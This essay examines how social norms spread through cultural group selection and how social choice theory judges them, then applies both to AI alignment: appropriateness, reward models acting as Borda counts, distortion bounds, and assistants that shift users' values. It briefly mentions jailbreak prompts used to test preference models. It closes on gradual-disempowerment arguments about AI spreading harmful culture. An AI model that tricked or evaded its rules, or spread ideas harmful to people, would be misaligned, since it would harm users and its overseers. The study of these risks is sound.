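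Rules that help the whole group can arise in this way without any competition between groups. The Cheyenne chiefs of North America once settled a dispute over a man who had borrowed a horse without permission. They then banned borrowing horses without asking, and announced that anyone who tried to keep one would get a whipping. Most horse owners would gain from such a rule, and the chiefs understood what it was for.

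The hypothesis predicts that rules will favour the powerful when power is unequal. A study of Malagasy households recorded 39 rules about authority, most of them governing how a man's wife and children should treat him. Children couldn't eat before their father, walk in front of him or bring a case against him, even if he was in the wrong. Food taboos among the Aranda of Australia likewise reserved the best food for elders, particularly older men.

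The same kind of custom can therefore have different explanations. A taboo on toxic fish protects the women who obey it, whereas a taboo on the best meat benefits the people who may still eat it. An overseer could tell them apart by asking whether the forbidden food is dangerous or desirable, and who is exempt.

Examples of rules that favour the powerful are easy to collect, so comparisons between societies are better evidence. Among the Kachin of highland Burma, some networks of villages treated families as equals and others ranked them under a chief. In the ranked networks, villagers unrelated to the chief had to give him a hind leg of every four-footed animal they killed, and offences against high-ranking people required more compensation. The more equal networks had neither rule. A comparison of 19 Polynesian societies found a similar pattern. However, the rules could partly cause the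 inequality, since a chief can use tribute to become more powerful.

Singh and colleagues accept that cultural group selection occurs and argue that enforcement can either help or hinder it. A chief might adopt a neighbour's rule because it would win him wars, or reject it because it would limit his own power. An overseer who relies on inherited norms needs to know whose interests shaped them, because rules that people made as equals are more likely to benefit all of them.

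### Hayek and the weakening of selection

In *The Fatal Conceit* (1988), the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that inherited rules about property, honesty and contracts spread through group selection, because the groups that followed them grew and prospered. Nobody had designed the rules as a system, and most people who followed them didn't understand their effects. He concluded that reformers should be wary of replacing such rules with ones they find easier to justify.

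Critics such as the economist Viktor Vanberg objected that a rule can benefit a group without its members having any reason to follow it, since each may do better if only the others follow it. Punishment could solve this problem, but if it can stabilise almost any rule, a rule's survival is weaker evidence that it is useful. Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, agrees with Hayek that norms usually develop by trial and error rather than central design, but gives duelling, blood feuds and foot binding as examples of harmful norms that lasted. Foot binding was the norm in China for centuries and then almost disappeared within a generation. If selection between groups had been the main force acting on it, we would expect a much slower decline.

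Hayek's argument for caution requires only that old rules may contain information that reformers lack, and the Fijian taboos are a good example. He didn't claim that every surviving rule is good. His argument is a reason to investigate a rule before abandoning it, but it doesn't settle what to do about a rule like foot binding, whose harm is plain.

Selection between groups may be weaker now, even if it produced useful norms in the past. Smith describes a version of the theory in which competition, especially war, sustains burdensome institutions, which would probably become simpler and less burdensome without it. In the Price equation, if trade, aid and peace narrowed the range of success in the three groups from 1.0–1.2 to 1.08–1.12, the between-group gain would fall from 0.018 to about 0.004. A loss of just 0.005 within each group would then make the norm decline. If people everywhere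 also watch the same films and copy the same celebrities, groups become more alike and the gain falls further. *The evolution of morality and the role of commitment* notes that a cancellation effect between groups also makes it harder for cooperation that requires sacrifice to evolve. For instance, a cooperative group has no advantage over equally cooperative neighbours.

Weaker selection between groups would be welcome if it meant fewer wars, and it would let people drop burdensome norms that only helped their group to fight. It would also let useful norms decay if their benefits were slow to appear or hard to see. Nobody has measured how far selection has weakened overall, and firms, religions and political movements still compete for members and imitators. But a norm that spread within the last few decades can't have survived 500 years of competition between groups, and older norms that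 did survive may have succeeded under conditions that no longer exist.

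## The social-choice account of what norms must track

An explanation of how a norm spread doesn't give anyone a reason to follow it. Foot binding must have had causes, but they wouldn't justify binding a child's feet. *Beyond Homo Economicus* (Anderson, 2000) likewise distinguishes the selective pressures that may spread a norm from what a group's members appeal to when they hold each other to it and punish violations.

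Social choice theory is the study of how to combine many people's preferences into one decision. It suggests that whether a norm is justified depends on how it relates to the preferences or interests of the people who live under it, not on how it arose. So a rule may be justified even if a chief imposed it for selfish reasons, and unjustified even if it helped a group outlast its neighbours.

People's preferences can differ from their interests. *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle* (Mongin, 2015) gives the example of a smoker who prefers to keep smoking although quitting would make his life better on the whole. The philosopher John Broome, quoted in *Pareto principle*, recommends distinguishing the connection between people's preferences and what should happen, which democracy makes, from the connection between what is good for each person and what is good overall. Much of social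 choice theory moves between the two, and the difference matters most when people are mistaken about what a norm will do.

### Choosing a norm from rankings

Suppose three villagers rank three rules for sharing water:

- Ana: equal shares, then shares by land, then first come, first served.
- Ben: shares by land, then first come, first served, then equal shares.
- Cleo: first come, first served, then equal shares, then shares by land.

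Ana and Cleo prefer equal shares to shares by land. Ana and Ben prefer shares by land to first come, first served. But Ben and Cleo prefer first come, first served to equal shares, so the majority preferences form a cycle. Whichever rule the village adopts, two of the three villagers prefer the same alternative to it.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem isn't confined to majority voting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) lists five conditions that we might want a procedure for combining rankings to meet:

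- Unrestricted domain: it works whatever rankings people have.
- Social ordering: it always produces a consistent ranking, possibly with ties.
- Weak Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does the group.
- Non-dictatorship: there is no one person whose strict preferences the group's ranking always follows.
- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.

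If there are more than two options, no procedure meets all five conditions. Majority voting fails to produce a consistent ranking in the water example. The Borda count, which gives an option more points the higher people rank it, always produces one but violates independence. Suppose three people rank the options A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A, with 2 points for first place and 1 for second. B beats A by 7 points to 6. If the two people move C to the bottom, so that their ranking is B, A, C, then A beats B by 8 to 7, although nobody has changed whether they prefer A or B.

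Groups can sometimes choose a norm sensibly despite Arrow's theorem, because people's preferences often have a structure that prevents majority votes from going in circles. Suppose five households are deciding how many days a year each must work on the canal. Their favourite numbers are 2, 4, 5, 9 and 20, and each household likes other numbers less the further they are from its favourite. Five days then beats every alternative in a majority vote. Duncan Black proved in 1948 that with preferences like these and an odd number of voters, majority voting always gives a consistent ranking, with the middle voter's favourite at the top. But if the villagers' preferences have no such structure, there may be no fact about which norm the group prefers until it has chosen a procedure, and that choice needs a justification too.

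Rankings also leave out how much people gain or lose. A rule that takes a little from a rich man to feed a poor one has one supporter and one opponent. So does a rule that takes from the poor man to buy the rich one another car. A procedure that uses only the pattern of rankings has to treat the two rules alike. Arrow accepted the restriction to rankings because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's.

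### Adding up benefits

The economist John Harsanyi reached a more positive result in 1955 by asking how people rank lotteries, which give each outcome a stated probability. Greaves explains in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* that Harsanyi's aggregation theorem applies to a fixed population and has three conditions. First, each person's ranking of lotteries must obey the axioms of expected utility theory, which means we can assign numbers to outcomes so that the person always ranks lotteries by the probability-weighted average of those numbers. Second, the overall ranking must obey the same axioms. Third, if one lottery is at least as good as another for everyone, it must be at least as good overall, and better overall if it is also better for someone. The third condition is called ex ante Pareto because it applies before anyone knows the outcome.

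The overall ranking must then be the one we get by adding up people's expected utilities:

overall value = Σᵢ Σₓ p(x) × uᵢ(x)

Here p(x) is the probability of outcome x, and uᵢ(x) is its utility for person i.

A coin toss shows why the conditions lead to a sum. Suppose one rule gives two farmers a utility of 2 each. Under another, a coin toss decides which farmer gets 4 and which gets 0. Each farmer expects 2 under either rule, so by ex ante Pareto the rules are equally good overall. But the overall value of the coin toss is the average value of its two possible results, so an equal division can't be worth more than those unequal results are on average. Anyone who thinks equality matters in itself has a reason to reject ex ante Pareto.

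Harsanyi's theorem is a clearer guide to norms than Arrow's. The ban on fine fishing nets, for example, is worth adopting if five neighbours gain 1 each and the fisherman loses 2. However, the unit of each person's utility is arbitrary. If we multiply all the fisherman's numbers by 3, they describe his preferences just as well, but his loss becomes 6 and outweighs the neighbours' total gain of 5. The theorem doesn't determine which scale to use, so we need some other way to compare one person's gains with another's losses.

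Amartya Sen and John Weymark also object that utilities derived from choices between lotteries may not measure well-being. A cautious person may assign a high utility to a modest but safe income because she dislikes gambling, not because the income makes her life go nearly as well as a large one would. Greaves replies that "well-being" had no precise numerical meaning before decision theory, so Harsanyi was entitled to supply one.

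### The duel

The formula above contains a single set of probabilities, so it assumes that everyone agrees about what is likely to happen, but people who argue about norms often disagree about this. *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives the example of two gentlemen who agree to fight a duel, although either could back down.

Call them Adams and Burke. For each man, winning is worth 1, losing (and dying) is worth −5, and no duel is worth 0. Suppose each thinks he has a 90 per cent chance of winning. Each then expects

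0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × (−5) = 0.4

so both prefer to fight. But one of them will win and the other will die, so the total will be 1 − 5 = −4.

| | Adams | Burke | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| What each expects | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| If Adams wins | 1 | −5 | −4 |
| If Burke wins | −5 | 1 | −4 |

Ex ante aggregation combines the benefits that members expect, each by their own beliefs, which gives the duel a total of 0.8. Ex post aggregation combines the benefits that members receive in each possible outcome, which gives −4 whoever wins. The results differ only because the men disagree about Adams's chance of winning. If they agreed on any probability, their expected benefits would also add up to −4. The chances they give themselves of winning add up to 1.8 instead of 1, so at least one man is overconfident.

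The same can happen with a norm. Suppose the members of a club vote on whether to settle insults by duelling, and each believes he is a much better shot than the others. The rule could win unanimous support, and every duel under it would leave the members worse off by 4 in total. The members' predictions would cause both the rule's popularity and the harm it does.

Arrow thought that only a philosophy of "systematically denying people whatever they want" could object to following unanimous preferences. The duel is a counterexample, because neither man wants what the other expects to happen. The payoffs are assumed to include everything the men care about. If Adams would rather die than look like a coward, backing down isn't worth 0 to him, and the duel may be less of a mistake than it seems.

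### Unanimity for contradictory reasons

Mongin calls it spurious unanimity when people share a preference but have conflicting reasons for it. In his main example, a poor country with old traditions considers a bridge to a rich, fast-changing neighbour. Some citizens expect and hope that the bridge will sweep away the old way of life. The others think their country is too small to interest foreign businesses, so they expect the bridge to add a little convenience and leave their traditions intact. Everyone wants the bridge, and an international organisation will pay for it.

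Mongin argues that the organisation shouldn't treat this agreement as a reason to build. An outside observer who is supposed to rely only on the citizens' reasons finds that those reasons conflict. The bridge may still be a good idea, but the observer would have to decide which group is right, and their agreement can't settle that.

People can also agree spuriously on a decision rule. In an example from *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025), some voters want an amendment to pass and others want it to fail. Each side believes that more than two thirds of voters share its view, so everyone supports a two-thirds majority rule. An obituary, *Philippe Mongin*, gives the example of two sides that agree to go to war because each is confident of winning. If neighbouring groups of herders all accept a custom of raiding for the same reason, their acceptance is poor evidence that the custom benefits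 them.

Spurious unanimity is also a problem for extending Harsanyi's theorem. Hylland and Zeckhauser in 1979, and later Mongin, showed that if beliefs differ, a group that maximises expected utility and always follows unanimous preferences ends up with a form of dictatorship. *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) proves a similar result for more general kinds of preference, so relaxing the assumption that people assign exact probabilities is not enough to solve the problem.

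Mongin extends his argument to cases without uncertainty. Suppose everyone knows that the bridge will destroy the old way of life and make poor people's lives easier. Cynics want it for the destruction and sentimentalists for the convenience, and each group puts up with the other effect. He thinks their agreement still carries no weight. This is less convincing than the duel, because nobody is mistaken and both groups will get a result they prefer on balance. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, see no problem with agreements that rest only on different tastes, because tastes can't be wrong.

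### Which agreements should count

Economists have proposed several ways to restrict the Pareto principle so that it no longer supports the duel. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler apply it only to options whose outcome probabilities everyone agrees on. If everyone is indifferent between two such options, the group must be too. They proved that this condition holds exactly when the group's utility is a weighted sum of its members' utilities and its belief is a weighted average of their beliefs. With equal weights, the group gives Adams a (0.9 + 0.1)/2 = 50 per cent chance of winning, and values the duel at −4.

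But an average of beliefs can be wrong even when everybody agrees. Mongin shows this with an urn example, to which we add numbers. One ball in ten is white and the rest are black. Two people each draw a ball, look at it in secret and put it back. An observer asks them how likely it is that the number of white balls drawn is even (0 or 2). Someone who drew a white ball will answer 10 per cent, because the number is even only if the other person also drew white. Someone who drew a black ball will answer 90 per cent. If both answer 10 per cent, their average is also 10 per cent, but the observer can work out that both drew white balls, so the number is certainly even.

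*Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) makes the same kind of objection to the restricted principle, which can force a group to follow a unanimous preference that every member would abandon if they pooled their information. In the urn example, the two people could avoid the mistake by telling each other their answers first. Villagers who compare observations before voting on a custom may also discover something that none of them knew alone.

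Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler propose a weaker restriction. A change counts as an improvement if everyone it affects prefers it given their own beliefs, and if they would also all prefer it under some single shared belief. Adams should fight only if his chance of winning is above 5/6, and Burke only if Adams's chance is below 1/6. No belief satisfies both conditions, so the duel fails the test.

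The test doesn't reject every agreement between people with different beliefs. In one of their examples, Agnes has an idea for a company that will make $10 million if it succeeds and lose $1 million if it fails. She thinks it has a 90 per cent chance but can't face the risk. Barry thinks it has a 30 per cent chance, but he will put up the money in return for half the profit. By his own belief he expects

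0.3 × $5 million − 0.7 × $1 million = $0.8 million

Both would find the deal worth making at any shared probability above 1/6, so its appeal doesn't depend on their disagreement. A village could apply the same test to a new irrigation rule that some families expect to work very well and others expect to help only slightly.

Ex post theorists, such as Peter Hammond, follow unanimous preferences only when they concern final outcomes. To choose under uncertainty, they combine the resulting utilities with the observer's own probabilities. This rules out the duel, but Mongin complains that the approach doesn't explain where those probabilities should come from. He also sees merit in the criticism that outcomes are never really final. If a rule's outcome is "more fish next year", people may still disagree about what that will lead to.

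### Is it paternalistic to set members' beliefs aside?

Overriding people's beliefs for their own good is paternalistic. *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* describes a standard objection to paternalism, that individuals know best what will make their lives go well and officials are likely to make mistakes. An official who acts on her own predictions instead of the villagers' may avoid their errors but make others.

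The objection is weak in the case of the duel, because we can reject the men's unanimity without knowing who shoots better. The total is −4 whoever wins. Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler claim only that society shouldn't use the men's agreement to justify a duel, not that it should stop the duel. Greaves reports a similar argument by Mongin and d'Aspremont, that people are sovereign over their tastes but their beliefs about facts don't deserve the same deference.

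Pensions are a harder case. Nielsen uses an ex post criterion to defend compulsory saving schemes in which people can't choose how to invest their contributions. If equally well-informed savers hold confident but conflicting beliefs about investments, they can't all be right. But one saver may have good reasons for her confidence, and the scheme will override her judgement along with everyone else's.

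The objection is strongest when all members make the same prediction. Suppose every family in a village believes that a herbal tea protects new mothers, and a visiting doctor believes that it does nothing. The families aren't betting against each other, so their agreement would still count under both restrictions on the Pareto principle. The doctor could reject the custom only by relying on her own belief, and would need good evidence for it. So these restrictions protect a group from disagreements that cancel out, but not from a shared mistake, which an overseer who learned the group's norms might inherit.

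The group could also agree in advance on when others may override its members. *Normative Economics and Paternalism* suggests that paternalism is compatible with liberal principles if reasonable people could voluntarily consent to a collective-choice rule with paternalistic tendencies. For example, villagers might agree that a council may suspend any remedy that fails a fair trial. Each would then have accepted the procedure, even if they later disliked a result.

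### Voting as a way of pooling predictions

If members agree about what they want but not about which rule would achieve it, their votes are predictions, and voting may produce a better prediction than any of them could make alone. The Marquis de Condorcet analysed this in 1785 in what we now call the jury theorem. Suppose 101 villagers vote on whether a closed fishing season would increase the catch. Each has a 55 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others. The probability that at least 51 are right is

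Σ C(101, k) × 0.55ᵏ × 0.45¹⁰¹⁻ᵏ, summed from k = 51 to 101

where C(101, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters from 101. It comes to about 84 per cent. As the number of voters grows, the probability approaches certainty.

The theorem also implies that adding voters makes the majority less reliable when each voter is more likely to be wrong than right. If each villager has a 45 per cent chance of being right, the majority is right only about 16 per cent of the time. With 1,001 such voters, it is right less than once in 1,000 votes. People can easily fall below 50 per cent when the evidence they see is misleading, as when patients who recover recommend a useless remedy and the others keep quiet.

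The main objection is that real voters aren't independent. Villagers who all believe the same trader vote no better than one person, and the same is true of a panel of AI judges that all make the same mistakes. The problem arises even if only 31 villagers follow the trader, who is right 55 per cent of the time, and the other 70 judge for themselves. When the trader is right, a correct majority needs only 20 of the 70 to be right too, which is almost certain. When he is wrong, it needs 51 of the 70, which happens about once in 600 votes. The majority is therefore right about 55 per cent of the time, so a shared error among fewer than a third of the voters removes almost all the benefit of voting.

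Traditional norms are especially likely to involve shared errors, since members learn them from the same parents and elders. A large majority in favour of an old custom may provide little more evidence than a single opinion. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, such as whether a closed season would increase the catch, and not to how much the villagers should care about future catches.

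### Voting on values and betting on beliefs

In *Shall We Vote on Values, But Bet on Beliefs?* (2013), the economist Robin Hanson proposes a form of government called futarchy. Elected representatives would define a measure of welfare, and betting markets would separately predict which policies would increase it. A policy would become law when the markets clearly estimated that it would raise welfare.

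Suppose a fishing region measures its welfare on a scale from 0 to 100. Traders buy and sell an asset that pays $1 for each point on the scale in ten years if the region adopts a closed season. If it doesn't, the trades are cancelled. A second asset works the same way but pays only if the region doesn't adopt the closed season. If the assets trade at $62 and $58, the market predicts that the closed season will add 4 points, and the region adopts it. A trader who thinks this prediction is wrong can expect to profit by betting against it, so people with good information have a reason to trade on it. Unlike voters, traders lose money when they are wrong.

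These bets are the kind of trade that Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler refuse to count as an improvement, because the two sides trade only because they disagree. Hanson can accept this, since his scheme justifies the bets by the information they give everyone else, not by the traders' expected gains.

The main objection is that the prices may reflect what tends to accompany a policy, not what the policy causes. Suppose the closed season has no effect at all. Welfare will be 70 if fish stocks are healthy and 40 if they are poor, and the two are equally likely. The region's council knows more about the stocks than the traders do. It goes ahead with a closed season 80 per cent of the time if stocks are healthy, because people can then afford to stop fishing for a while, and 20 per cent of the time if they are poor. Traders who understand this will value the assets at

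0.8 × 70 + 0.2 × 40 = 64 if the region adopts the closed season

0.2 × 70 + 0.8 × 40 = 46 if it doesn't

The policy would appear to add 18 points. Hanson wants prices to settle the decision, which removes much of the problem as long as nobody with better information can influence that decision. The region could also make some decisions at random and count only the bets on those. Neither remedy helps with the vote on values. Members still have to agree on a measure of welfare, and if they choose it by combining rankings, Arrow's theorem applies to that choice.

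### Justifying a rule to each member

Contractualists ask whether each person has reason to accept a rule. They deny that a large enough total benefit can justify the rule to the people who lose by it. In *The Order of Public Reason* (2011), the philosopher Gerald Gaus argues that a moral rule has authority over a society's members only if each would, after a reasonable amount of good thinking, have sufficient reason to endorse it. Each member compares the rule with having no authoritative rule on the matter, which would leave everyone free to act as they like.

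In the water example, suppose Ana, Ben and Cleo would each accept any of the three rules rather than have none. All three rules then pass, and no rule is worse than another by everyone's ranking. Gaus doesn't rank them. He thinks whichever one people settle on in practice will be justified, so how a norm developed can affect which rule is justified, but only among the rules that pass. He avoids Arrow's result because he doesn't require a complete ranking for the group.

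Gaus also allows people to endorse a rule for different reasons, so he disagrees with Mongin. He would let the cynics and the sentimentalists have their bridge. The duelling club is less clear, because the answer depends on how much thinking his test requires. A member who thought long enough might notice that everyone else was just as confident, and that half of all duellists lose.

The strongest objection is that the test gives every member a veto. The fisherman who would lose 2 from a ban on fine nets may prefer to have no rule, and he could then block the ban even though it would give his five neighbours 1 each. A person who does well when others are unprotected could block most rules that would protect those others. Gaus can reply that the fisherman would accept the ban if he thought properly about his own interest in a system of rules that also restrains his neighbours. But the more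 thinking and information the test attributes to him, the less it depends on what he actually believes. If the test assumes that he reasons perfectly from all the facts, it gives his judgement no more weight than the ex post theorists do, and somebody else has to decide what he would conclude.

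## Where the two accounts of norms disagree, and what follows for training AI systems

Someone can use cultural group selection to explain how norms spread and social choice theory to decide which norms to follow. The two conflict only when people treat an answer to one of these questions as an answer to the other. A traditionalist may argue that a norm must be good for people because it has lasted. An economist may infer that people want a norm because they follow it, but women may all wear a veil that none of them likes.

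Anyone who thinks norms should serve the group's survival, whatever that does to its members, disagrees with social choice theorists about values. Historical evidence could not settle that disagreement. But most of the dispute is about how much we can learn from a norm's survival about whether it benefits the people who live under it.

### Four cases

We could keep the norms that have lasted, follow what members prefer given their present beliefs, or judge norms by how members' lives turn out. These policies lead to different judgments about four kinds of norm.

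| Norm | Keep what has lasted | Follow members' preferences | Go by how lives turn out |
|---|---|---|---|
| A useful custom nobody understands, such as the Fijian fish taboos | Keep | Keep, until members stop believing the reasons they give for it | Keep, once someone has measured the benefit |
| A harmful norm everyone endorses, such as an old remedy that slowly poisons people | Keep | Keep | Drop |
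| A norm that wins wars and worsens lives | Keep | Keep, if each group expects to win | Drop, if neighbouring groups do too |
| An arbitrary rule that supports enforcement, such as the Awá's rules about arrows | Keep | Keep, if members care about it | Keep, if the reassurance is worth the burden |

Deference works best with the fish taboos, because it protects women before anyone has measured the danger. But the two accounts of norms don't always disagree. With the poisonous remedy, a social choice theorist who counts members' expectations sides with the traditionalist, and only one who counts outcomes would object.

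The warlike norm is a hard case because a village that gives it up alone may lose its land. Yaman, Leibo and colleagues (2022), in *The emergence of division of labor through decentralized social sanctioning*, note that a norm of encouraging farmers to become soldiers may save a group with hostile neighbours but only waste labour in a group without them. They simulate cultural group selection by changing a group's norm slightly and keeping the change if it raises members' average payoff, minus a small penalty for each extra rule. This makes group success almost the same as members' payoffs, so we can't use the simulation to estimate how often the two diverge.

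In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, Buchanan and Powell compare arbitrary rules to military drill. Soldiers learn complicated parade-ground movements that are useless in combat, because the practice makes them obey orders without thinking. A pointless taboo might likewise train people to follow the rules that matter. However, how good this habit of obedience is depends on the rules people go on to obey.

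### The case for deference

Buchanan and Powell reject deference to old norms, but they describe the argument for it. One premise, shared with Hayek's case for caution, is that a norm's long survival is evidence that it benefits the group. Another is that norms depend on each other in ways nobody fully understands, so removing one that seems pointless may do damage elsewhere.

Their own example shows how this could happen. A norm that stigmatises women for having children outside marriage obviously harms those women. But in a society that gives unmarried mothers no support, the norm might leave women as a class better off over the long run, which a reformer who counted only the punishments would miss.

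They reply that harmful norms also evolve and persist, for several reasons:

- Circumstances change. Herders in lawless regions may have needed a reputation for violent retaliation to protect their animals, but their descendants keep the code of honour after courts and police arrive.
- Powerful people benefit. Many former colonies kept criminal justice systems that colonial rulers had designed to protect themselves, because the new elites found them useful too.
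- Nobody can afford to stop first. Foot binding began among wealthy elites and then spread. Once almost every girl had bound feet, binding gave none of them an advantage, but a family that stopped alone would have ruined its daughter's chances of marriage.
- People copy badly. They imitate prestigious individuals, who may be wrong, and misjudge what works when causes are complicated, as with disease.

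They also find a tension in the argument that norms are too interconnected to change. Selection can improve a system only if some parts can change without wrecking the others. If changing any norm made a whole society collapse, cultural evolution could not have adapted societies to anything, and there would be no accumulated wisdom to defer to.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks every norm supports every other, but some norms may still depend on each other in ways that reformers overlook. Buchanan and Powell accept this and think reformers should take the risk of unintended harm seriously.

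The claim that a norm's persistence isn't even weak evidence of a useful function goes too far. If half of all new norms are useful and the rest harmful, and 60 per cent of the useful ones last three centuries but only 30 per cent of the harmful ones do, then two thirds of the norms that last are useful. Persistence would be no evidence of usefulness only if harmful norms lasted at least as often as useful ones. The examples show that harmful norms often last, but nobody has compared the two rates.

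Researchers could list old customs that nobody can explain, without first looking at their effects, and then measure those effects. If most of the customs proved useful, and more useful than recent customs in the same places, that would support deference. So would cases where a community dropped a norm and suffered harm that reformers hadn't foreseen. Evidence that old norms mainly benefit the people who enforce them, or that members abandon them once they learn their effects, would support reform.

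Buchanan and Powell point out that predictions of disaster from interracial marriage, same-sex marriage and in vitro fertilisation failed. Because they picked well-known cases, the sample isn't fair. Their proposal for future cases is better. A society can relax a norm in one jurisdiction or under narrow conditions, as some have done with physician-assisted suicide, and watch what happens while it can still reverse the change. But such a trial will miss harms that take a generation to appear, and people may still disagree about whether one group's gain justifies another's loss.

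### Taking a community's norms as the standard

AI developers face a similar choice when they decide whose standards to train on. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2024), in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence*, want systems to do what is appropriate in each setting, so a comedy-writing assistant should behave differently from a customer-service representative. They define norms by sanctions, meaning approval and disapproval. A behaviour is normative if people conventionally encourage it, or discourage the alternative, even among strangers. To learn a norm in this sense, a system has to learn what people praise and punish.

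The later paper by Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing … quilt* (2025), rejects the assumption that rational people would eventually agree on a single ethics. It recommends that AI systems attend to context and keep adapting, that communities be able to customise them, and that many bodies share in governing them. One reason is that people often follow useful practices without knowing why they work. People also punish violations of important and silly rules alike, so they can't easily tell which of their own rules matter.

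The economist and legal scholar Gillian Hadfield co-wrote the study of silly rules, which likewise treats a group's norms as something AI systems will have to learn. Leibo and colleagues also draw on her work with Barry Weingast for the idea that institutions can hold a society together even when its members disagree about values. For example, a person may accept a judge's ruling they dislike because they consider the process valid.

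This approach suits everyday manners, where the local convention is often all there is to get right, but it is riskier when the norm is harmful. A system that learned from sanctions in a village where families bound girls' feet would learn that binding was appropriate, even if every parent privately hated it. The 2024 paper acknowledges that appropriateness can stabilise bad behaviour. The 2025 paper adds that accepting disagreement doesn't mean "anything goes", and gives as an example of a limit that war crimes are widely condemned. But foot binding isn't a war crime, and the paper's main aim is to prevent violent conflict. A society can achieve that while many of its members live badly.

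### What preference learning does with disagreement

Conitzer and colleagues argue in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) that developers should choose openly whose feedback to collect, what kind to ask for, and how to combine it. Developers who make no such choice still end up with a rule for combining feedback. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell show in *Distributional Preference Learning* (2023) that in standard preference learning this rule is Borda count.

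They imagine a chatbot that advises students on applying to college. Customers compare replies, some of which mention the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. If 80 per cent of customers are well off and prefer other advice, a standard reward model will score the other advice higher by ln(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. The chatbot then mentions the grant less, which slightly helps most students and badly harms those who can't afford college without it. A student's income affects the comparison but isn't included in the reward model's input. The researchers call such information hidden context.

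With more than two replies, the reward model ranks them by Borda count, which here means how often each reply wins on average against the others. The reason lies in how training fits the scores. Leaving aside a small technical correction, the best fit for each reply a satisfies

Σ (actual rate at which a beats b) = Σ 1 / (1 + e^(r(b) − r(a)))

where r is the learned score and both sums run over all the replies b. The right-hand side rises with r(a), so a reply with a higher average win rate must get a higher score.

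Developers can therefore change the winner by changing which replies they include. In the earlier Borda example, three raters rank the replies A, B, C and two rank them B, C, A. If raters compare only A and B, A wins 60 per cent of the time and gets the higher score. If the developers add C and raters compare every pair equally often, A still wins 60 per cent of its comparisons, but B wins 70 per cent and comes first. The three raters who prefer A could restore its lead by pretending to prefer C to B. Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that raters have an incentive to misreport in this way.

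Their remedy is to learn a range of possible scores for each reply instead of a single number. A wide range can reveal disagreement that an average would hide. They tested this on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. Penalising replies with widely spread scores made the preference model much less likely to favour replies to jailbreaks, prompts that trick a chatbot into breaking its rules. But the method only detects disagreement, so developers still have to decide what to do about it.

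### How much welfare comparisons can lose

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, ask how far training on comparisons can fall short of the best average result for users. In their model, each user gives every reply a utility between 0 and 1. The probability that a user prefers one reply to another follows the reward model's formula, with β times the utility in place of the learned score. A larger β means that users more reliably choose the reply they value more. A method's distortion is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves.

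Take β = 5, and suppose that information about the grant is worth 1 to a fifth of students and 0 to the rest. Essay tips are worth 0 to that fifth and 0.12 to everyone else. The grant information then wins

0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.354 = 0.48

or 48 per cent of comparisons. Standard training favours the essay tips, whose average utility is 0.096, although the grant information would give 0.2.

A cleverer method can't simply correct for this. If every student valued essay tips just 0.014 more than grant information, grant information would also win 48 per cent of comparisons, but essay tips would be the right choice. With one comparison per student, the data can't distinguish the two groups. The overseer in the corridor had the same problem, except that here the data don't identify the users' objectives.

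Gölz and colleagues proved that with one comparison per user, every method has a distortion of at least about β/2. At β = 5 the exact bound is about 2.53, so in some cases no method can guarantee more than about 39 per cent of the best average utility. Nash learning from human feedback comes close to this limit. Its goal is a mixture of replies that no other mixture would beat in more than half of comparisons. The standard method's distortion is at least about β, and can grow exponentially with β when developers keep the trained model close to the original, as they usually do.

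These are worst cases, so they don't show how much welfare users lose with real chatbots. The utilities are also only those reflected in users' choices. If students wrongly expect essay tips to get them into college, even a method with no distortion would maximise the benefit they expect rather than the benefit they get.

### When norms and assistants change each other

So far the standards have stayed still while developers measured them. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, a paper from July, model people whose values change while they use personal assistants. V stands for a user's values, M for the assistant's model of them, and E for the values that would suit the user's current circumstances. At each moment,

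change in V = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

change in M = λ(V − M)

Here α is how strongly the assistant influences the user, w is how quickly the user learns from experience, and λ is how quickly the assistant updates. The assistant learns from the user's past, so it pulls the user back towards old values. If circumstances change at a steady speed v, the user ends up behind by

v(α + λ) / (λw)

With the paper's default values (α and λ at 0.1, w at 0.05) and a speed v of 0.002, the lag is 0.08, compared with 0.04 without the assistant's influence. The user may not notice, because the assistant falls behind too, and the gap between them is only v/λ, or 0.02, however strong the influence.

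The paper also describes "normative mode collapse", in which strong social influence pulls distinct groups towards a common average that suits none of them. If one group's best value is +1 and another's is −1, both end up near 0. This result doesn't depend on the assistants, whose influence disappears from the equations at equilibrium. But in an extension of the model, values that a developer builds into every assistant have a similar effect.

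Tomašev and colleagues suggest weakening the assistant's influence, and updating it faster, when the user has fallen behind. To do this, the assistant would need access to E or a proxy for it. The model also treats fitting in with the changing environment as good for the user, and its utility can stand for either happiness or social fitness, so it ignores the difference between welfare and success. If a society drifted towards persecuting a minority, an assistant that held its users to their earlier values might benefit both them and their neighbours. Tomašev and colleagues acknowledge that their model can't distinguish helpful from harmful change.

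### Culture that no longer depends on people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that human participation has kept culture roughly compatible with human welfare. Until now, ideas and practices could spread only through people. Many spread because they helped the people who adopted them. Others were harmful, but an ideology that ruined its followers tended to run out of followers, or their community lost out to others. AI systems can now write, recommend and pass on ideas themselves, so a harmful ideology might no longer need healthy human followers.

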